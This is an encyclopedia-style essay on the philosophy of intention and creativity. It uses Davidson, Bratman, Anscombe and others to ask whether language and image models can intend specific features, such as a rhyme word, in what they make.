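# Intention in Creative Work, and Whether an AI System Can Intend to Make Something Specific

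## What it means to intend to make something specific

An intention is the state of being settled on doing or making something. A potter who intends to make a vase has gone beyond liking the idea and has decided, at least for now, to make one, so she only has to work out how. Philosophers of action study what this state is and how it differs from wishing and predicting. Philosophers of art are interested in it too, because people usually credit a poem or a building to someone who meant to make it.

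The topic has a new use now that computer programs produce poems, pictures and music on request. Almost all philosophers who discuss these programs deny that they author works of art. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Iwan Williams and five co-authors (abstract on Williams's PhilPeople page), examines a central argument for that denial, which is that authoring a work of art requires intentions and current AI models have none. Williams and the co-authors doubt that the models have none. Whether they are right depends partly on what an intention is and partly on how specific it has to be, since someone can mean to write a poem without meaning to write the particular poem that results.

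### Belief, desire and intention

Suppose Ana, a potter, believes that there is a red vase on the table. Her state of mind combines a stance (believing) with a content (that there is a red vase on the table). Philosophers call such a state a propositional attitude. They use "proposition" to mean what a that-clause expresses, which can be true or false. Ana could take other stances towards the same content, such as hoping or fearing that there is a red vase on the table, or wanting there to be one.

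If the table turns out to be bare, Ana's belief is false and she ought to give it up. Her desire is not false, and if anything has to change, it is the table. This difference is called direction of fit. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes belief as having a mind-to-world direction of fit and desire as having a world-to-mind one.

Suppose Ana intends to make a red vase. Her intention has the same direction of fit as her desire, since the world has to come to match it, but it is subject to stricter demands. If Ana knows she has only enough clay for one piece, she can reasonably want both a red vase and a blue bowl, but she can't reasonably intend to make both. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, counts this pressure to fit one's intentions together, along with a pressure to keep them reasonably stable, among the features that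 separate intentions from simpler kinds of goal-seeking. An intention also differs from a prediction. If Ana expects to get clay on the floor and the floor stays clean, she has not failed at anything.

People talk about intention in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts with three: Ana may intend to make a vase next week, knead clay with the intention of making a vase, or shape the vase intentionally. Philosophers disagree about how these are related, and about whether the underlying state is a kind of desire, a kind of belief, a mixture of the two, or a distinct state.

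"Intentionality" is the property of being about something, which is different from intending to do something. Ana's belief has intentionality because it is about a vase. A photograph of the vase has it too, although a photograph intends nothing. Similarly, if researchers found that a state inside an AI program was about rabbits, they would have found intentionality, but they would still have to show that the program intended anything concerning rabbits.

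### Do people intend actions or propositions?

So far we have treated intention as one of the propositional attitudes. Some philosophers object that Ana intends *to make a vase*, which is something to do, rather than *that a vase be made*, which is something that might be the case.

One argument that the object of an intention is an action rather than a proposition is that a plain intention is hard to put into a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I intend to go home". "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that the speaker does not care about arriving. "I intend that I will have got home" suggests not caring whether one gets there by one's own doing. "I intend that I go home" sounds like a resolution about a general habit. This problem does not arise if the object of an intention is an action. But grammar is weak evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia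 of Philosophy points out that people also say "the baby desires to be held", even though desire is a standard example of a propositional attitude.

Ferrero defends the view that the content of an intention is a proposition, expressed by a that-clause. Someone can intend to be at a party tonight and not care how they get there, even if friends carry them in asleep. Their goal is a state of affairs, being at the party. Their own agency belongs to the attitude of intending, which moves a person towards a goal and succeeds only if it brings that goal about. If Ana intends to put a red vase on her table and a neighbour leaves one there, she has what she wanted but has not carried out her intention. On this view, the content of her intention need not mention her own actions to explain why. *Propositionalism about intention* replies that actions are the natural starting point and that defenders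 of propositions have yet to meet the burden of proof.

An intention can be equally exact whether its object is an action ("to make a vase with a narrow neck") or a state of affairs ("that there be a vase with a narrow neck"). The distinction matters more when we ask whether a machine can intend something. If only actions can be intended, an internal state that represents a finished line of verse is not enough, and the system must also in some way represent *writing* that line as something for it to do. If Ferrero is right that states of affairs can be intended too, the state may represent only the finished line, and researchers need to investigate how it drives what the system produces.

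### From "something" to a particular word

A writer might intend to write something, to write a couplet about a rabbit, or to write a couplet about a rabbit with "rabbit" as its last word. Each intention is more specific than the one before, in the sense that fewer pieces of writing would fulfil it. A shopping list would fulfil only the first.

Here is a couplet that would fulfil all three:

*She raids the beans from force of habit,*
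*My neighbour's fat and fearless rabbit.*

Two writers could write the same birthday poem, rhyming "habit" with "rabbit". One might start with a blank card and no subject, write an opening line ending in "habit" with some vague animal in mind, then look for a rhyme and find "rabbit". The other might have promised a child that the poem would end on "rabbit" and built the opening line to get there. The first writer intended at the start only to write something, and formed the intention to use "rabbit" a line later. One therefore has to ask when a maker intended a feature, as well as whether they did.

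Ferrero's party example also shows that an action can be either a means to a goal or part of the goal. A guest who plans to drive because it is convenient would be just as happy with a lift from a friend. For a guest who wants to arrive only by car, to show off the car, driving is part of the goal. Similarly, a writer who uses "rabbit" because it rhymes would happily take another rhyme, but a writer who has promised "rabbit" would count any other word as a failure. A reader can't tell from the poem which writer wrote it, but forbidding the word would reveal the difference. The first writer would find another rhyme, while the second would have to break the promise or argue.

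A result can also match a content that nobody intended. Word cards dropped on the floor could, with enormous luck, land in the order of the couplet above. Even when someone intended the result, the match may be an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who intends to skip breakfast and then does so only because they forget about it. What the person intended happens, but not through intentional action. A finished work is therefore poor evidence of how specific its maker's intention was, and the process of making it is better evidence.

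### Having an intention and behaving as if one had it

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools. Someone could predict its behaviour quite well by supposing that it intends to keep the room at twenty degrees, though few people think it intends anything. An as-if intention is one that we can suppose in order to predict behaviour, whether or not it exists. On the ordinary view, a person who has an intention also has an actual state that produces the behaviour.

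The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases, and that nothing more is required. He answered the objection that a thermostat would then have beliefs by saying that nobody needs to treat it as a rational agent, because a description of its design predicts its behaviour just as well. Critics reply that this makes having a mind depend on how clever the observer is, since an observer who could calculate every physical event would never need to mention beliefs. Others hold that a system has beliefs only if it has internal states that have the right content and cause its behaviour.

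Language models complicate the question in a way that thermostats do not, because they learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer what the likely author of a passage was trying to communicate, represent that intention internally, and continue the passage accordingly. Representing an intention is not obviously the same as having one. A crime novelist represents a murderer's intentions and uses them to decide what the murderer says. But the novelist also intends to write the book, and it is unclear whether a model has any comparable intention. Andreas made the limited claim that such models could serve as building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

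### How a program produces text and pictures

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units joined by numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), "be" should get a high probability. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This loop produces a couplet one token at a time.

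Engineers train the network by having it predict the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long, and adjusting its weights a little after each error. They then train it further on sample conversations and people's preferences so that it answers requests.

A program built this way might still represent the end of a line while it writes the beginning. Concluding from its design that it cannot is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Getting good at predicting rhymed verse might well require some internal record of the rhyme to come. Finding out whether a given model keeps such a record requires examining that model, because the loop alone doesn't show it either way. Reading the working notes that many recent models write before they answer doesn't settle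 much either. A plan may appear in those notes, but there is evidence that their contents can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, make pictures by gradually removing random speckle. In training, engineers add speckle to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the software starts with nothing but speckle. The network estimates what to remove, influenced by the prompt, which has been converted into numbers. The software removes a little and repeats the process. Broad layout tends to emerge before fine texture. (Other generators assemble pictures from tokens, much as a language model assembles text.) If the prompt is "a red vase on a table", the user has specified the colour but left the shape of the neck open. The same prompt with different starting speckle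 yields a different neck, so the neck in the finished picture has a definite shape that nobody asked for.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of calculation. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, which the network revises based on the other tokens. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers can record all of them, which no one can do with the activity in a poet's brain, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

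Probing is one way to supply labels. To find out whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers record its activity on many sentences whose answer they know and train a simple classifier, the probe, to distinguish the two cases. They then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on. If it does well, the activity carries the information, but the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something else that usually accompanies it. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which probes for whether the model registered a statement as true did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. Similarly, in the rabbit example, a probe that predicts "rabbit" from the activity at the end of the opening line might only be detecting "habit".

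Steering tests whether a model uses a pattern in its internal activity. Researchers add or remove the pattern and see how the output changes. When they erased the information about singular and plural, models got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so the models had been relying on it. A more striking example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found a map of the board in its activity, and when they flipped a square on that map, the model's next moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board.

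This is good evidence of cause and effect, but weaker evidence about what kind of state is the cause. A strong enough intervention can also produce activity that would never arise in the model by itself, and the result is then little evidence of how the model normally works. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods that match internal patterns to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile for this purpose, and that such research should rest on behaviour.

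Intending may be hardest to distinguish from predicting. When Ana predicts that a friend will say "rabbit", her prediction does not cause the friend to say it, whereas a language model's prediction of the next word is used to produce that word. A state in the model that encodes "rabbit" a line in advance could therefore be a forecast of how such couplets usually go, or something closer to a goal. Direction of fit suggests where to look for a difference. If the state is only a forecast, it should change to fit the words that follow. If it works more like a goal, the words should change to fit it, so replacing "rabbit" with another word inside the model should make the rest of the line lead up to the replacement.

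## Three accounts of intending and trying, from the cases that shaped them

A state inside a model that made the rest of a line lead up to "rabbit" would steer the writing, but steering alone doesn't seem to be enough for intention, since a thermostat's setting steers the heating. Donald Davidson, Michael Bratman and Elizabeth Anscombe, who gave three of the most influential accounts of intention, disagree about what else is needed. All three worked from small, everyday examples in which some of the things that normally go together in human action (wanting a result, expecting it, planning for it, trying to get it) occur without the others.

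### Ten carbon copies

People used to copy documents by stacking sheets of paper with carbon paper between them and pressing hard while writing on the top sheet. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes a man who is trying to make ten legible copies this way but is not confident that he is succeeding. Davidson holds that if the man is making ten legible copies, he is doing so intentionally, although he does not know that he is succeeding.

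The case counts against the popular view that nobody can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. In its favour, people announce their intentions by saying "I am going to", which sounds like a prediction, and the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out how odd it is to say that one intends to go to a concert but may not go. Davidson attributes the oddness to telling someone. If Ana the potter tells a friend that she intends to come to dinner, the friend will count on her, so she should say this only if she believes that she will come. Nobody counts on her if she keeps the intention to herself. Davidson also argues that reasons for intending are usually different from reasons for believing. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, gives the example of getting up early. He intends to do it because he has a seminar to prepare, and he believes that he will because he trusts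 his alarm clock.

A defender of the popular view can reply that the man with the carbon paper intends only to *try* to make ten copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that he would then have done everything he intended even if the tenth sheet were blank. Yet he would surely look at the blank sheet and think he had failed. Still, the case does not show that belief is irrelevant to intention. On a weaker view, which the encyclopedia also describes, forming an intention makes a person more confident of the result than they would otherwise be. The man probably fits this view, since he should rate his chances of making ten copies higher than he did before he decided to press hard.

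Artists are often in his position. A potter can intend to get a particular crackle in a glaze even if only one firing in five produces it.

### From reasons to judgements

In 1963, Davidson thought he could explain intentional action without supposing that there is a state of intending. Someone who flips a switch to light a room wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson called this pair of attitudes the primary reason for the action, and held that it causes the action. He brought in causes because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A driver approaching a turn has a reason to raise his arm, which is to signal, but he may raise it to wave to a friend instead. Davidson thought that only a causal connection could explain the difference between acting for a reason and merely having it.

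In Davidson's example, a person flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. It is intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting a prowler". Similarly, a brush stroke might be intentional as a horizon and unintentional as a line exactly one third of the way up the canvas.

This account cannot explain an intention that someone has not begun to act on. In a 1978 paper, Davidson gives the example of a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it. The person has an intention, but there is no action whose causes we could describe. So intending must be a state of its own, and Davidson concluded that the same state is present while people act. When he writes the "a" in "action", his attitude towards writing the "c" is the same as it would be towards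 anything else he was about to do. On this view, people who write intentionally have intentions about letters and words they have not yet written.

Davidson distinguished intending from wanting. He might want to go to London next week without intending to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more. In his view, a want corresponds to a judgement that an action is desirable in some respect. Eating a poisonous sweet, for example, is desirable in so far as it is sweet and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. He called such judgements *prima facie*. An intention, he proposed, is an unqualified, or "all-out", judgement that an action of a certain kind is desirable, given everything the person believes about how things are and will be. He compared it to an interim report and denied that it had to be anything like a resolve or a commitment.

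Few philosophers have been satisfied with this. Bratman raised an objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about choices between equally good options. Suppose Ana considers two glazes equally good for a vase and picks one. If her intention were a judgement that this glaze is better than the other, she could not have made the choice. If it were only a judgement that this glaze is no worse, she would intend to use both. The other common objection is that people act against their judgement. A smoker can conclude that he ought to quit and decide to carry on. Davidson answered that the smoker judges only that the reasons he has considered favour quitting, while judging all-out that smoking is better. That seems a strained description of most smokers. Both objections suggest that deciding involves more than judging, and writers seem to make such decisions all the time when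 they choose between two equally good words.

### Causes that go astray

Davidson himself described a case that raises a problem for any account that explains intentional action by its causes. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They have caused the movement that would satisfy the want, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

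In a parallel case, a painter has spent a month on a grey seascape and wonders how a streak of red would look in it. She wants to see the streak, and she believes that tipping the pot in her hand would produce it. The thought of risking a month's work makes her hand shake, and red paint spills across the canvas in just the streak she had imagined. Her desire and belief caused the streak, it matches what she had in mind, and she may be delighted with it, but she did not make it intentionally.

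Davidson distinguished three ways of spilling coffee. A person may tip the cup to spill the coffee. He may tip it thinking that it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is something he does, though not intentionally. Or someone else may jiggle his hand, in which case the spill is not his action. The painter's spill is closest to the third case, except that her hand moved because of her own wish for the streak.

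Requiring that an intention to do an action be among its causes solves only part of the problem. It would exclude the climber's case, because the climber never formed an intention to let go, and Speaks suggests that a simple theory of this kind helps with some of the cases. But it doesn't help with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes the person nervous, and the nerves cause the shaking. The intention therefore causes the shaking, but in the wrong way for the shaking to be intentional.

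Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is, and *Davidson on Pure Intending* quotes his admission that he could not pick out the right sort of causal process without also explaining how people reach decisions. Some philosophers think the problem is hopeless, while others look for the answer in guidance. If the painter had tipped the pot on purpose, she would have watched the paint run and changed the angle when it went wrong. Her shaking hand would have spilled the paint without any such correction. Guidance seems the more promising answer, and we can test for it by interfering with an action halfway through and seeing whether anything corrects for the interference. A steering experiment that shows only that an internal state causes a language model to produce a word doesn't show whether the model would make such corrections.

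### Two video games

Bratman begins with plans. People decide in advance what they will do because they can't work everything out on the spot, and because they need to fit their actions together with one another and with what other people do. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions are typically parts of such plans, and that they are a distinct state of mind which cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. (Computer scientists later gave the idea formal definitions, such as "choice with commitment", a phrase that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes from Cohen and Levesque.)

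Suppose Ana intends to sell a vase at a fair on Saturday. Bratman's account places three demands on her:

- Consistency. Given what she believes, she must be able to carry out all her intentions together. She would break this demand by intending both a vase and a bowl with clay for only one.
- Means-end coherence. If she believes that she has to fire the vase by Thursday, and that she won't do it unless she intends to, then she must intend to fire it by Thursday or give up the fair.
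- Stability. She should not reopen the question every morning. She can change her mind, but she needs a reason to think about it again.

Her plan can leave a lot undecided. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), which applies Bratman's ideas to artificial systems, gives the example of intending to buy a loaf of rye bread "and maybe something else".

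These demands explain how Ana can choose between two equally good glazes. Once she has chosen one, the matter is settled and she can plan on using it, whether or not she thinks it is better. This is an advantage over Davidson's account. But it is unclear why people should respect these demands. Bratman's original answer was that people who respect them get more of what they want in the long run. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is hard to see why that would make it rational to respect them on an occasion when doing so doesn't benefit them. Bratman has since added that consistency and coherence are part of governing oneself, which has a value of its own.

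Bratman used the demand for consistency to argue, in stages, against what he called the Simple View, according to which someone who does a thing intentionally must have intended to do it.

A player is guiding a missile towards a target in a video game. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts he will hit the target. He does hit it, in the way he was trying to and because of his skill, so he hits it intentionally. According to the Simple View, he therefore intended to hit it, which so far causes no difficulty.

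The player, who is ambidextrous, now plays a second game at the same time with his other hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He hits target 1 intentionally, as before, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. But he is trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so if he intends to hit target 1, he must also intend to hit target 2. Having both intentions is still no problem, because for all he knows he could hit both targets.

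In the last stage the games are linked, and the player knows it. If he is about to hit both targets at once, both machines shut down. He can win a reward by hitting either target, but he cannot hit both. He decides to go for both anyway, because the better chance of hitting one outweighs the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1 exactly as he did before.

It still seems that he hit target 1 intentionally. If the Simple View is right, he intended to hit it, and since he treated the two targets alike, he also intended to hit target 2. But he knew that he could not hit both, so these intentions would be inconsistent and he would be irrational. He isn't irrational, because going for both was a sensible way to play. Bratman concludes that the player intended neither to hit target 1 nor to hit target 2. He was trying to hit each of them, and perhaps he intended to try, but one can try for an end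 without intending it.

The player hit target 1 intentionally. He follows each target separately, adjusts one hand to the position of target 1, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. Someone might object that what he did intentionally was to hit *one of the two targets*, which he could consistently intend. That description would fit a person with one gun who fires in the general direction of two targets, but it is too weak for the player.

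A more serious objection is that consistency might be a good rule with exceptions, including this one. Bratman replies that the player gains nothing from having inconsistent intentions, because trying for each target already gives him the best chance of the reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann complained that this leaves too many states that resemble intentions. The player aims at target 1, works towards it and adjusts his hand to reach it, yet on Bratman's view he doesn't intend to hit it. Other philosophers propose that he has a partial intention to hit each target, much as a person can partly believe something.

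This disagreement is about more than wording. If the player had settled on hitting target 1, he would leave target 2 alone, and he could make other plans on the assumption that he will hit target 1. But he keeps aiming at target 2 and doesn't plan on hitting target 1. Similarly, a poet might work on two last lines for a poem that has room for only one. She is trying to make each line good enough to end the poem, but she hasn't yet settled on either.

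Bratman found that the side effects of actions also show the difference between doing something intentionally and intending it. A runner knows that a marathon will wear down his sneakers, a family heirloom, and thinks about this as he runs. Bratman says that he wears them down intentionally. But he doesn't *intend* to wear them down, as evidenced by his never looking for ways to make sure it happens. He does intend to get to the track by nine, so he works out how to get there. A useful test of whether someone intends something is therefore whether they look for ways to do it.

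### The man at the pump

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the water at its source. We can ask the man why he is doing what he does, and then ask why again about his answer. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this chain of answers, he is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. If he knows about the poison and wants the people in the house dead, the chain continues to his poisoning them.

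For Anscombe, an action is intentional under a description if the question "Why?", asking for a reason for acting, applies to it under that description. If the man knows nothing about the poison and someone asks him why he is poisoning the household, he will reject the question by answering that he didn't know he was. He is therefore not poisoning anyone intentionally. *Anscombe's Intention*, from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, has a similar example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that his saw is squeaking. Someone who answers "for no particular reason", however, accepts the question and says that there is nothing more to tell.

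The question also separates intentions from predictions. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" might support it with evidence, such as the books she hasn't opened. But if she explains the point of failing, such as getting out of a career her parents chose, she is expressing an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes that Anscombe does not press this contrast at the start of her book and returns to reasons for acting only when she discusses intentional action.

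Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it or inferring it from evidence, and she called this practical knowledge. The man at the pump, for example, does not learn that he is pumping by watching his arm. She illustrated practical knowledge with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. The list has the direction of fit of an intention, because the purchases are supposed to match it, while the record has that of a belief, because it is supposed to match the purchases.

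The man with the carbon paper is a hard case for Anscombe. If we ask him why he is making ten copies, he may say that he isn't sure he is managing it, but that the committee has ten members. He accepts the question by giving a reason, so by that test he is making ten copies intentionally. But he does not know, with or without observation, that he is making them. The two parts of Anscombe's account, the question and the knowledge, seem to conflict in this case.

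The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply from her defenders. A person can be crossing a road and never reach the other side. In the same way, the man can be making ten copies, and know it, even if he is not sure that they are going through the first time. This reply works well if he can check the stack and press again, but less well if he has one set of paper and one attempt. It also has trouble with intentions for the future, such as when someone who knows he is forgetful intends to post the bills on the way to work.

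A more modest reply is that the man knows what he is doing under *some* description, since he knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Davidson accepted this much, because he thought that action requires such knowledge. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that the usual reading, on which Davidson rejected Anscombe's demand for a special awareness of one's own actions, overlooks how important an agent's beliefs are in Davidson's early papers. The carbon copier is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people know everything they are intentionally doing, but not to the weaker claim that they know something they are intentionally doing.

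A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on even the weaker claim. A person recovering from paralysis, whose hand is under anaesthetic, tries to clench it into a fist behind their back. The hand does clench, and the person seems to have clenched it intentionally, but they have no idea whether it moved and know little more than that they are trying.

### What trying is

The carbon copier and the player of the two games also know that they are trying. This suggests that trying might be what all intentional actions have in common. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will* (1980), and Jennifer Hornsby, in *Actions* (1980), both defended this idea, even for actions so easy that nobody would ordinarily mention trying.

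Their argument uses an onlooker. Suppose Ana is about to open a jar of glaze, which she does every day without difficulty. A friend wrongly believes that the lid is stuck, and thinks, "She'll try to open it, but she won't be able to." Ana opens the jar. The friend was wrong that she would fail, but seems to have been right that she would try. If the friend had not been there, Ana would have done exactly the same thing, because the friend's doubts had no effect on her. So she must have tried in that case too. An onlooker could doubt the success of almost any intentional action, so it seems that people who act intentionally always try.

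Wittgenstein remarked that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it, and Davidson also thought that in many cases trying isn't necessary. Defenders of the onlooker argument answer that "she tried to open the jar" sounds wrong only because people say it when there was some difficulty or failure. A remark can be misleading but true, as when someone says that a surgeon was sober this morning. Davidson can't easily reject this answer, because he explained the oddness of "I intend to go, but I may not" in much the same way. The onlooker argument shows that we can truly say Ana tried, but it doesn't show that an extra event, the trying, took place in her before the lid turned.

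A medical case makes it more tempting to believe in the extra event. William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in one arm. If the patient closes his eyes and is asked to raise the arm while someone holds it down, he is astonished to open them and find that it has not moved. Bratman mentions this as a standard argument that every intentional action includes an act of will. It seems that the patient did something, and that all he can have done is try. If trying can occur without movement, it is natural to suppose that it also occurs when the arm goes up, and that it makes the arm go up.

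Hornsby drew that conclusion. On her account, a person's action of raising their arm *is* their trying to raise it. The trying causes the muscles to contract and the arm to rise, so the arm's rising is an effect of the action rather than part of it. James's patient tried in the same way, but his trying didn't have its usual effect and so was not an arm-raising. Her account has the awkward consequence that actions take place inside the body, before any movement that other people can see. A visitor to Ana's studio would see only the effects of her actions.

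O'Shaughnessy treated trying, which he also called striving, as a basic kind of mental event that we cannot break down into wanting, believing or intending. He thought that when a bodily action succeeds, the trying includes the movement itself, so a single event has both a mental and a physical side. On this account, Ana's actions don't happen only inside her. He also thought that people can strive without intending anything. Someone absorbed in a book may move their tongue around in their mouth for no reason, without noticing until something draws their attention to it. O'Shaughnessy called this a "sub-intentional" act.

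O'Shaughnessy's example goes further than the video games because the reader's tongue moves with no intention behind it. The player tries to hit a target without intending to hit it, but he does intend something, such as giving each game a try. If O'Shaughnessy is right, trying requires less than intending, and evidence that a person or a machine is working towards a result is not yet evidence that it intends the result.

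### Williams's five marks

Iwan Williams, one of the philosophers who doubt that current AI models lack intentions, listed five features that philosophers have associated with intentions, to compare them with states inside language models. He explains the list in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. The examples below are his.

| Mark | What it means | Example |
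|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to make the world match its content | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing that there is beer in it |
| Reach in time | Intentions can concern the next moment or the distant future | Clicking one's fingers now; retiring in one's sixties |
| Abstraction | Intentions can be detailed or leave a lot open | A dancer's exact movements; getting some well-paying job |
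| Commitment | The state settles what to do when desires conflict, and stays settled unless there is good reason to reconsider | Deciding to eat the chocolate cake, after wanting both to eat it and to lose weight |
| A role in planning | The state leads to further intentions about means, and rules out intentions that conflict with it | Intending to go on holiday next summer, and so choosing a place and buying tickets |

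Williams does not offer the list as a definition. He suspects that "does it have intentions?" may have no clear yes or no answer, because a state can have some of the marks and lack others, or have them to some degree. The marks also depend on one another. For example, an intention to get some well-paying job is so abstract that it needs further planning, and someone who commits to nothing cannot plan. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, his verdict on language models is mixed.

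The five marks are not equally demanding. A thermostat arguably has a state with a directive function, and so does the player who is aiming at target 1. Commitment and a role in planning, for which Williams relies heavily on Bratman, do much more to separate intentions from other goals. The list also leaves out the agent's knowledge of what it is doing, which Anscombe cared about most, so a system could have a state with all five marks and still lack that knowledge. Nor does the list include anything that corresponds to Davidson's judgement that an action is desirable.

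### What each account would require of an artificial system

On Davidson's earlier account, a program that writes a couplet ending in "rabbit" writes that ending intentionally only if it has something like a desire for the ending and something like a belief that the words it is writing will lead there. Both must cause the words in the right way, though it is unclear what the right way is. On his later account, the program must judge that ending on "rabbit" is desirable given everything it considers, not merely because the word rhymes. It does not need to be confident of succeeding.

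On Bratman's account, the program would intend to end on "rabbit" only if it had settled on that word. The choice would have to last while the program wrote the words in between, lead it to an opening line that made the ending possible, and rule out endings that didn't fit. A program that kept both "rabbit" and "habit" as options until the last moment might be trying for each, like the player with his two targets, but it would not yet intend either.

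For Anscombe, to intend its couplet the program would have to know what it was writing without reading the words back, and the question "Why that word?" would have to apply to it. A program that could explain its couplet only by examining the finished text would be in the detective's position. If it wrote "carrot" by mistake, it would also have to treat the word as the error, rather than revise its account of what it had meant to write.

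Hornsby's and O'Shaughnessy's accounts are harder to apply because they concern creatures that move their bodies. The program would need something that counts as trying and could happen even if an engineer blocked its output, just as the patient tried to raise an arm that someone was holding down. Engineers could find calculations that continue when they block the output, but they would still need a reason to call those calculations an effort to write something. Neither philosopher gives a test that would work for something without muscles.

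## Paint knocked onto a canvas: whether creativity requires intention

A program that intends nothing might still be creative, unless creativity requires intention. Many philosophers think it does, and one of their strongest examples comes from Berys Gaut. A visitor in a studio accidentally knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut holds that the visitor has not been creative, because the picture came about purely by luck.

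The spilled picture is a problem for a definition many psychologists use, that a thing is creative if it is new and valuable, because the picture is both. Philosophers therefore often add that a creative thing must come from an agent acting on intentions. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls this requirement the intentional agency condition.

Examples from nature also seem to support the condition. Gaut denies that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant and distinctive canopy, because a tree has no beliefs or desires and so does not act. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes imagine someone saying, "That sunset is creative." They think most listeners would take this for nonsense, although nobody would object to calling the sunset beautiful.

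### The argument from accident

Gaut's example suggests the following argument:

1. The spilled paint forms a picture that is new and valuable.
2. The visitor was not creative in producing it.
3. So being creative takes more than producing something new and valuable.
4. What the visitor lacked was an intention to make a picture.
5. So nobody is creative without acting on an intention.

The fourth step is the weak one. The visitor had no intention to make a picture, but they also used no skill, chose no colours, didn't decide when to stop and couldn't do it again if they tried. Any of these might be the reason we don't call them creative.

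Gaut himself does not single out intention here. Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, points out that he asks only for "a relevant purpose". Purpose is one of four things that make up what Gaut calls flair, and he has an example of a maker who lacks each of them:

- Purpose. The visitor had none.
- Understanding or skill. Charles Goodyear, who discovered how to vulcanise rubber, mixed it with one available material after another.
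- Judgement in applying rules. Someone painting by numbers doesn't need any.
- An ability to evaluate the work. Some chimpanzees go on adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away.

Gaut also allows creative people to make use of luck. Suppose the visitor looks at the spill, likes the way the blue is running into the white, and tilts the canvas to send it further. From then on, the visitor seems to be making something. They formed an intention and began using their judgement at the same moment, so we can't tell from this version which of the two matters.

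The tree is a better test because its canopy doesn't form by accident. Brainard observes in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that a houseplant likewise grows towards the window neither by accident nor intentionally. If the tree isn't creative, creativity requires more than the absence of accident. But a tree lacks skill and judgement as well as intentions, and not everyone shares Gaut's view of it. The art theorist Rudolf Arnheim wrote that the arrangement of a tree's branches is creative.

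Paul and Stokes give the example that comes closest to removing only intention. They imagine a world whose inhabitants make things much like our pictures and tools, but by instinct, as easily as we breathe. Paul and Stokes think this world contains no creativity, but it is hard to be sure. Breathing is the same every time, and if the instinct produced only one kind of bridge, we might well think the inhabitants no more creative than spiders. If it produced an ingenious new bridge for each river, many people would be tempted to call them creative. Readers who already think image generators are creative will probably say the same of these people, so the example is unlikely to change anyone's mind. Paul and Stokes say that none of their arguments is conclusive on its own.

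### Tuning

A result may be neither intended nor lucky. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan gives the example of a guitar tuned to an open chord. It is no accident that the strings harmonise when someone strums it. He thinks training tunes a neural network in much the same way, by adjusting its millions of parameters, and that genes and experience tune a songwriter. The songwriter can then produce songs that he didn't intend but that aren't flukes. Neil Young, for example, says he stops writing as soon as he starts to think.

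On this view, the visitor was not creative because nothing had tuned them to produce pictures by knocking over paint, and this explanation need not mention intention.

But creativity must require more than tuning, since nobody calls the guitar creative. Brainard's houseplant raises the same problem, because evolution has tuned it to grow towards the light. Pearson and colleagues add that a single success might still be a fluke, and that a tuned machine might keep producing the same picture.

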